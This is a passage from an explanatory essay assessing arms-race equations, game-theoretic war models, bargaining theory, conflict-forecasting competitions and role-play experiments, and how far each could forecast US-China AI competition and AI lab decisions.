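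India and Pakistan provided some of the better evidence for the model. According to Smith, their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed more signs of a stable action-reaction pattern than other cases did. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) reviewed this rivalry and the wider literature, and found limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in records of spending or military strength over time.

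The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Researchers have measured military spending both as a total and as a share of national income. If two countries' economies both grow by 5 percent a year and each always spends 4 percent of its income on defence, their military budgets rise together, which looks like a race, but the shares stay constant. Results can also change with the exchange rate researchers use to compare budgets and with the other influences they include.

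Expectations, which Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000) discuss in *The econometrics of arms races*, can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If Pakistan expects India to buy tanks next year and buys its own now, Pakistan's reaction comes before India's purchase. Another approach is to compare many countries, as Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) did in *Determining Military Expenditures* with data from 1988 to 2003. Such a comparison can show whether countries with heavily armed rivals spend more on their militaries, but it is less suited to showing whether a particular country responds when a particular rival changes its spending.

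With so many measures to choose from, a researcher can keep changing them until the model fits, or blame them when it doesn't. Still, some reactions to rivals' arms are hard to deny. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. A test on total military budgets could easily miss this policy, because a government can pay for ships by spending less on soldiers.

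### Testing a game of war and negotiation

Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. His equations do not model the decision to go to war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman modelled that decision in *War and Reason* (1992). In their International Interaction Game, two states can leave things as they are, make demands, negotiate, give in or fight. Each state compares the expected value of its options, given its chance of winning and what it would gain or lose.

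Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman tested the game on 707 dyad-years, all from Europe between 1816 and 1970. A dyad-year is one pair of states in one year, such as France and Prussia in 1870. Bennett and Stam applied the same methods to the whole world from 1816 to 1984 in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (2000). They found support for the theory among politically relevant pairs, which usually means neighbours and pairs that include a major power, but the results were less clear among all pairs of states.

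Their companion paper, *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000), used a different statistical method and controlled for other influences. The game's predictions still correlated with what states did, but some key predictions had smaller effects on the odds of conflict when the data included every pair of states. Many of those pairs are far apart and have little to fight about, so a model could do well on them just by predicting peace.

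Bennett and Stam then compared the game with many rival explanations in *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2003). Variables from other theories predicted conflict better than the game did, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. The game's performance also varied by region.

| Region | How well the game predicted conflict |
|---|---|
| Europe | Reasonably well |
| Middle East and Asia | Somewhat less well |
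| Americas and Sub-Saharan Africa | Worse than useless: conflict was rarer when the game predicted war |

Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes Western preferences. A political scientist disagreed in the Duck of Minerva post, partly because the Americas are hardly non-Western. He argued that the game's failures reveal a leader's preferences only if the leader was playing that game. The game leaves out civil war, which has been a much greater risk than war between states in the Americas and Sub-Saharan Africa. A president worried about a rebellion may avoid a foreign war that would otherwise look worthwhile.

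His explanation is plausible, but he also arrived at it after seeing the results. One could test it by checking whether the game does better in African and American countries that faced little risk of rebellion. If culture were the cause, the game should fail there too.

Even a successful test may not support the theory it was meant to test. The theory in Bueno de Mesquita's earlier book, *The War Trap*, seemed to do very well in a systematic test. *War and Expected-Utility Theory* argues that the theory did not follow from its assumptions, and that the version he tested was closer to a theory he claimed to have discredited. Researchers have to turn "expected value" into numbers they can find for hundreds of states, and those numbers may fit several theories.

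### What bargaining theory leaves to chance

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 from the fighting. War is then worth 30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon's main answer was that states don't know how much their opponent would suffer in a war, and they have reasons to bluff about how much they would suffer themselves.

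Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that a difference in strength does not cause a war if both states know about it, because they can allow for it in the settlement. Only something that at least one of them does not know can cause a war, and outside observers seldom know more than the governments involved. Researchers may therefore be able to tell which pairs of states could fight, and even when a crisis is likely, but predicting which crises become wars would be little better than guessing.

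Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. State A knows its own war cost is 20, but knows only that State B's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. A's best demand is 65. That leaves B with 35, while fighting would give B an average of 50 minus its war cost. B therefore fights if its cost is below 15, which happens 30 percent of the time. A has made no mistake, because it accepts some risk of war in return for a better settlement if B's cost turns out to be high.

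Gartzke originally calculated that the chance of war in this example was always 50 percent, which would have given researchers a figure to look for in large samples. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected this. If B's cost can be anything up to C, the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30 percent when C is 50, 10 percent when C is 25, and zero when C is 20. Nobody can measure these costs well, so nobody knows what share of crises should end in war if the theory is right.

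Coletta and Gartzke warn that testing only the direction of an effect, such as whether war is less likely when A's costs are higher, may also fail. For example, if states with high costs tend to face opponents whose costs vary more, the high costs would make war less likely while the greater variation would make it more likely.

Fearon proposed another cause of war that would be easier to observe. A state may attack a rising rival now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its greater power later. Gartzke thought such wars must be rare, since both sides would expect a long and ruinous fight and try hard to avoid it. If he was wrong, shifts in power should help predict wars even when neither side is bluffing.

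### Significant variables and poor forecasts

A variable can have a clear statistical link to war and still be of little use for predicting it. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 country-years, half from poor countries and half from rich ones, civil wars start in 3 percent of the poor country-years (150 wars) and 1 percent of the rich ones (50 wars). The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so a researcher would call poverty highly significant. But the best guess for any single country and year is still "no war", even if the country is poor. Predicting war in every poor country-year would be wrong 97 percent of the time and would miss a quarter of the wars.

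*The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) found that variables that were statistically significant in two leading models of civil war added little to the models' ability to forecast. The p-value, the usual measure of significance, shows how surprising a pattern would be if there were no real link, not how much knowing the variable improves a forecast.

Ward and colleagues argued in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013) that political scientists should respond by forecasting more. A model can fit past wars by matching coincidences in the data, and forecasting events outside that data exposes this. They also expected better data and methods to make forecasts more accurate.

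Researchers at the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) then organised a competition, described in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022). Fifteen teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflicts involving African governments between October 2020 and March 2021. They submitted their forecasts before the events, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes.

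For October 2020, every country-level model had a smaller squared error than the organisers' benchmark model. But all of them did worse than a forecast of no change on a score that also penalised getting the direction of change wrong. Two models that made forecasts for small areas beat the no-change forecast on one version of this score, and one of them relied mostly on past violence. An average of all the entries, weighted by performance, had almost as small a squared error as the best country-level model.

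Theory gave no decisive advantage in predicting conflict. Flexible models that learned patterns from large amounts of data performed well compared with simpler ones, including those with variables suggested by theory. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that models did particularly well if they accounted for violence persisting over time and clustering in space, even with few other predictors. The competition compared statistical models and mostly concerned conflicts within countries, so it did not directly test bargaining theory.

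A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because deaths stay at zero in most places in most months, but it is useless as a warning because it never predicts an outbreak. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. The competition therefore supports some of Gartzke's pessimism, since it found the continuation of a war much easier to forecast than its start.

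### Two AI powers reacting to each other

One could apply Richardson's equations to the United States and China by letting x and y stand for their spending on AI data centres. Exponential growth in both would not show that the countries were reacting to each other, just as it did not for the alliances before 1914. Spending could also grow because American companies race one another and because better chips encourage everyone to build. A proper test would check whether adding Chinese spending improves a forecast of American spending based on past American spending. A few years of annual figures are not enough for that, and the strength of the reaction could change as AI develops, as it seems to have changed between India and Pakistan when they became nuclear powers.

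Reactions may be easier to see in specific decisions than in total spending, as they were in British shipbuilding. China's investment in its own chips after the American export controls is a likely example. But China had reasons to want a chip industry before the controls, so one would have to estimate how much it would have invested without them.

The International Interaction Game did worst in regions where the main threat to leaders was probably at home. Models of AI rivalry that treat a state as one player could fail for the same reason. Given the disputes within Washington over chips, someone using a model with only two players could mistake a domestic quarrel for a response to China.

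Gartzke's argument applies most directly to threats of sabotage, because a government has reasons to exaggerate both its fear of a rival's AI project and its willingness to accept retaliation. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) shows that states may also gain from keeping each other guessing about their military strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Race models often treat what each side knows as fixed, although the two governments partly control it. Models could still identify dangerous conditions, such as a nearly finished secret project, without predicting whether a particular threat would lead to an attack.

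AI might also cause the kind of war that Gartzke considered rare, if one state were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. The warning sign would then be a rapid shift in power, which outsiders have some chance of seeing. Historical data are of little use for estimating how often this would happen, because no past technology has shifted power as quickly as some people expect superintelligence to.

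Richardson's prediction that rivals react to each other's spending was wrong for most of the twelve pairs, though right for India and Pakistan until the late 1990s. The predictions of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's game were right more often than chance among politically relevant pairs, but wrong in two regions and less accurate than other explanations. Nobody has tested either model on AI powers.

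## Forecasts made in advance: game theory in intelligence work, European law-making and conflict tests

In the ViEWS competition, teams had to commit to their forecasts before the fighting happened. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *War and Reason*, has used game theory to forecast political events in advance since the 1980s, sometimes for the CIA. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago, who co-wrote the 2026 model of competing AI labs, is a different person.) Other researchers have compared the forecasts from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's model with simple averages, and game theorists' forecasts with students' forecasts.

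### From expert scores to a forecast

Bueno de Mesquita's original model needs a question whose possible answers lie along a single scale, such as how many years three governments should give carmakers before a new emissions standard applies. Experts list everyone who could affect the answer and score each one's current position, influence, and salience, meaning how high a priority the question is for them.

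| Government | Preferred delay | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| B | 6 years | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| C | 10 years | 70 | 50% | 35 |

The first forecast is the weighted median, the position that would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. A, with the shortest delay, has less than half the total weight, but A and B together have more than half, so the forecast is B's six years.

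The model then simulates bargaining, in which each government considers challenging every other government to adopt the challenger's position. The model treats the target's salience as the chance that it resists. If the target resists, the challenger's chance of winning is its share of the support, counting each government by its weight and by how strongly it prefers one position to the other. The steps below assume that nobody minds risk and that nothing changes without a challenge.

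- **A and B:** B gives in to A 60 percent of the time. If B resists, A wins 45 percent of the time, because C sides with B. A therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 2) = 1.12 years. B expects to gain only 0.38 years by challenging A, which nearly always resists. Both expect to gain, so they clash, and B moves to A's position because it expects less.
- **A and C:** A expects to gain 3.58 years, while C expects to lose 0.44 by challenging A. C offers a concession of 0.44/3.58 of the six-year gap and moves to about 9.3 years.
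- **B and C:** These two also clash, and C would have to move to six years. Governments accept whichever offer moves them least, so C makes its smaller concession to A instead.

The positions are now 4, 4 and 9.3, and the median has dropped from six years to four. B held the middle position but cared too little to defend it. Further rounds start from the new positions, and in this example the forecast stays at four. A much simpler method skips the bargaining and takes the weighted average of the starting positions, which is 6.5 years.

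The rules for who moves come from *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by the Australian defence researchers Scholz, Calbert and Smith. They had to piece the model together from many publications because no single one explained it fully.

### What the CIA's 90 percent means

Bueno de Mesquita's model is best known for being right about 90 percent of the time in more than 1,700 cases. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he attributes this figure to Stanley Feder's published assessments of the model's use at the CIA. He admits that the figure's meaning is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

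The government analysts who supplied the scores were also right about 90 percent of the time, so the model did no better on that measure. But it was more precise by Feder's account, predicting the exact outcome about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts. When the two disagreed, the model was right.

Outsiders cannot check this record because most of the forecasts are unpublished. One impressive published forecast is from 1984, when Bueno de Mesquita wrote that Khamenei and Rafsanjani were best placed to dominate Iranian politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani president. Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* lists other successful forecasts, including those of the Good Friday Agreement and the Tiananmen Square massacre, but a success rate cannot be calculated without also counting the failures.

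Much of the forecasts' accuracy may also come from the scores fed into the model. An analyst who knows what every actor wants and how much power it has already has most of what a forecast needs. Bueno de Mesquita has also made forecasts from information that students found on the internet, so secret intelligence may not be essential. The CIA comparison is better evidence that the model adds something, since the model used the same information as the analysts. But it doesn't show that the simulated bargaining was responsible, because a weighted average of the same scores might have been just as precise.

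### A reconstruction without the code

Bueno de Mesquita never published the original model's code, which belongs to his former firm, but he said he had published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build a close version. Scholz and colleagues tried to rebuild it using his 1994 example of ten European countries that disagreed about when an emissions standard should apply to medium-sized cars. Bueno de Mesquita had published graphs of the contest as three of the countries saw it. For two of them, the reconstruction placed every rival in the correct quarter of the graph. It matched the third graph only if he had mislabelled Luxembourg as the Netherlands.

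The original model forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on longer, and the countries agreed on 8.83. The weighted average of their starting positions was 7.4, so in this case the bargaining steps improved the forecast. The reconstruction's forecast depends on when the user stops it. It gave 8.4 years after one round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6.

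Scholz and colleagues could not reproduce an example from 1997 at all. They also found that the results changed sharply with the assumed chance that a rival keeps its position if nobody challenges it. Bueno de Mesquita had set this chance at 100 percent in one paper and 50 percent in others. Without the code, nobody outside the firm can tell whether these problems come from an unreliable model or from an incorrect rule in the reconstruction.

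### Averages against bargaining in the European Union

Robert Thomson and colleagues tested the original model against several others in their 2006 book *The European Union Decides*. They used 162 issues that the European Union had already decided, so the predictions were not made in advance. Experts had placed each member's position on a scale from 0 to 100. Christopher Achen, one of the book's editors, found that a weighted average of these positions did at least as well as any of the more complex models, including some that represented the EU's institutional rules in detail.

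Bueno de Mesquita then tested a new model on the same issues and nine others. The new model adds a score for how firmly each actor holds to its position, called resolve, and makes actors uncertain whether a rival would rather fight or compromise. The table shows the average error in points.

| Forecast | 9 issues with scores for resolve | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | All 162 issues |
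|---|---|---|---|
| New bargaining model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Original bargaining model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Median starting position | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

The original model did worse than the weighted average in every column. Bueno de Mesquita considers the EU an unfair test because its members deal with each other constantly and can trade a concession on one issue for support on another. His models are for disputes in which actors can coerce each other. But the new model beat the weighted average on the 37 issues, where he expected less cooperation, and on the nine issues for which he had complete data.

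Those results are encouraging, but nine issues is a very small sample, and the outcomes were known when he tested the model. He also chose some of its rules by judgement and found that removing one kind of uncertainty made its forecasts worse. Such comparisons may lead a modeller to choose rules that suit the data being tested.

A model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues had the lowest average error on the full set, 19.5 points. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. This is also game theory, but it predicts where the parties will settle without simulating each threat and concession.

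### Game theorists, students and role-players

Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested game theorists' forecasts rather than a particular model. He sent descriptions of real disputes to 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. They chose the most likely decision from a short list, as did students using their own judgement. Other students acted out the disputes in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

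Across six disputes, the game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, the students 28 percent and the role-players 64 percent. Picking at random would have scored 27 percent. But the game theorists' lead over the students came from one case, about a drug company's board, in which they scored 84 percent. The consumers on the other side had no representative, so there was nobody to negotiate with. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left that case out and found that the game theorists did no better than chance. (He is a forecasting researcher, not the Stuart Armstrong of the 2013 AI model.)

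Some commentators replied that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added the takeover, the grievance and the water dispute below, three kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast.

| Dispute | Chance | Students | Game theorists | Role-players |
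|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers deciding on a steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
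| Nurses and hospital managers | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The most common answer among role-playing groups was right in seven disputes, compared with three for the game theorists.

Critics of the 2002 study said 21 experts were too few. Armstrong answered that surveys of expert opinion need only five to 20 people, because each expert draws on knowledge of many other people's behaviour. He also argued that any bias favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and wanted their field to look good. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), another critic, Bolton, objected that designing a role-play requires game theory. That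 seems doubtful here, since the students only read a description and a role and then improvised.

A more serious problem is that the experiments may not have tested game theory. Green concedes there is no evidence that the experts built formal models. In the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each dispute, and six of those who declined to take part said that applying game theory to such problems was inappropriate. The results show that knowing game theory did not improve people's judgement, but they don't show that a formal model failed.

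Independent researchers also need to repeat the experiments. Armstrong had collected much of the role-play data, and he told Green that the 2002 paper would be accepted if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. The participants did not know how the disputes had ended, but for most disputes the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions afterwards. Someone forecasting an open dispute has to write that list without knowing the outcome, and may leave it off.

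### Which AI decisions suit a formal forecast

The formal models did best when forecasters knew who the actors were, could place the possible outcomes on one scale and had well-informed scores. A series of similar decisions also helps, because it lets forecasters compare a model with a simple average. But repeated dealings between the same actors can favour compromise over coercion, as in the EU.

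| Condition | AI laws and chip rules | Decisions inside labs |
|---|---|---|
| Known actors | Mostly: departments, legislators and companies | The labs are known, but often not who decides within them |
| A single scale | Often, such as the deadline for reporting an incident | Sometimes, such as weeks of delay |
| Informed scores | Many actors state their positions publicly | Outsiders often learn of a decision only afterwards |
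| Repeated decisions | Several on chip exports since 2022 | Many releases, but few pauses |

AI legislation fits these conditions best. A forecaster could score the parties to the next law on incident reporting much as experts scored the countries in the car example. Bueno de Mesquita's approach also allows any number of actors, so it could treat the Commerce Department, the Treasury, Congress and Nvidia separately, whereas most race models treat the United States as one player.

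The chip rules of November 2026 would still have been hard to predict with the model. The Megaspeed scandal changed how much legislators cared about the issue, and scores from a month earlier would not have reflected that change. A forecaster could update the scores after such a shock, but the model cannot predict the shock itself.

Pauses by labs are even harder to forecast. Outsiders did not know in August 2026 that Anthropic had stopped some training, so they could hardly have scored the positions of the people who made that decision. Release dates are more promising because they lie on a single scale, and labs release models often enough that a forecaster could build a track record within a year. The baseline for comparison would be the lab's usual interval between releases.

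### Acting out the AI race

Role-play might suit decisions that depend on how a few rivals react to each other. Before a new electricity market opened, New Zealand's Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened.

Several groups have run role-plays about AI, including Intelligence Rising, in which participants play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. In these games, races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and players often made international agreements that then came under strain.

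These observations show what can happen when people act out a race under the game's rules, but nobody has scored them as forecasts against real events. Green's role-players faced one dispute with a short list of outcomes, while a game about AI's future covers years of invented developments, and its designers decide what the technology can do. Players who have read about an AI race may also act out the story they know. The high accuracy of Green's role-players is therefore little evidence that these games are accurate.

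A closer equivalent would use a decision that is still open, such as whether OpenAI or Google will postpone a training run after Anthropic's delay. Ten groups could act it out separately, while other forecasters used a formal model, their own judgement and a baseline of "no change". Everyone would record a forecast before the labs acted. It would take a few dozen such tests to show whether role-play or formal models work for AI.

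According to Feder, the original bargaining model was more precise than the CIA's analysts. On European Union decisions, however, its mean error was larger than that of a simple weighted average. Game theorists' forecasts of other people's conflicts were wrong about as often as students' forecasts. Nobody has tested the new bargaining model's advantage in coercive disputes on forecasts that outsiders can check, and nobody has tested either model or role-play on AI decisions.
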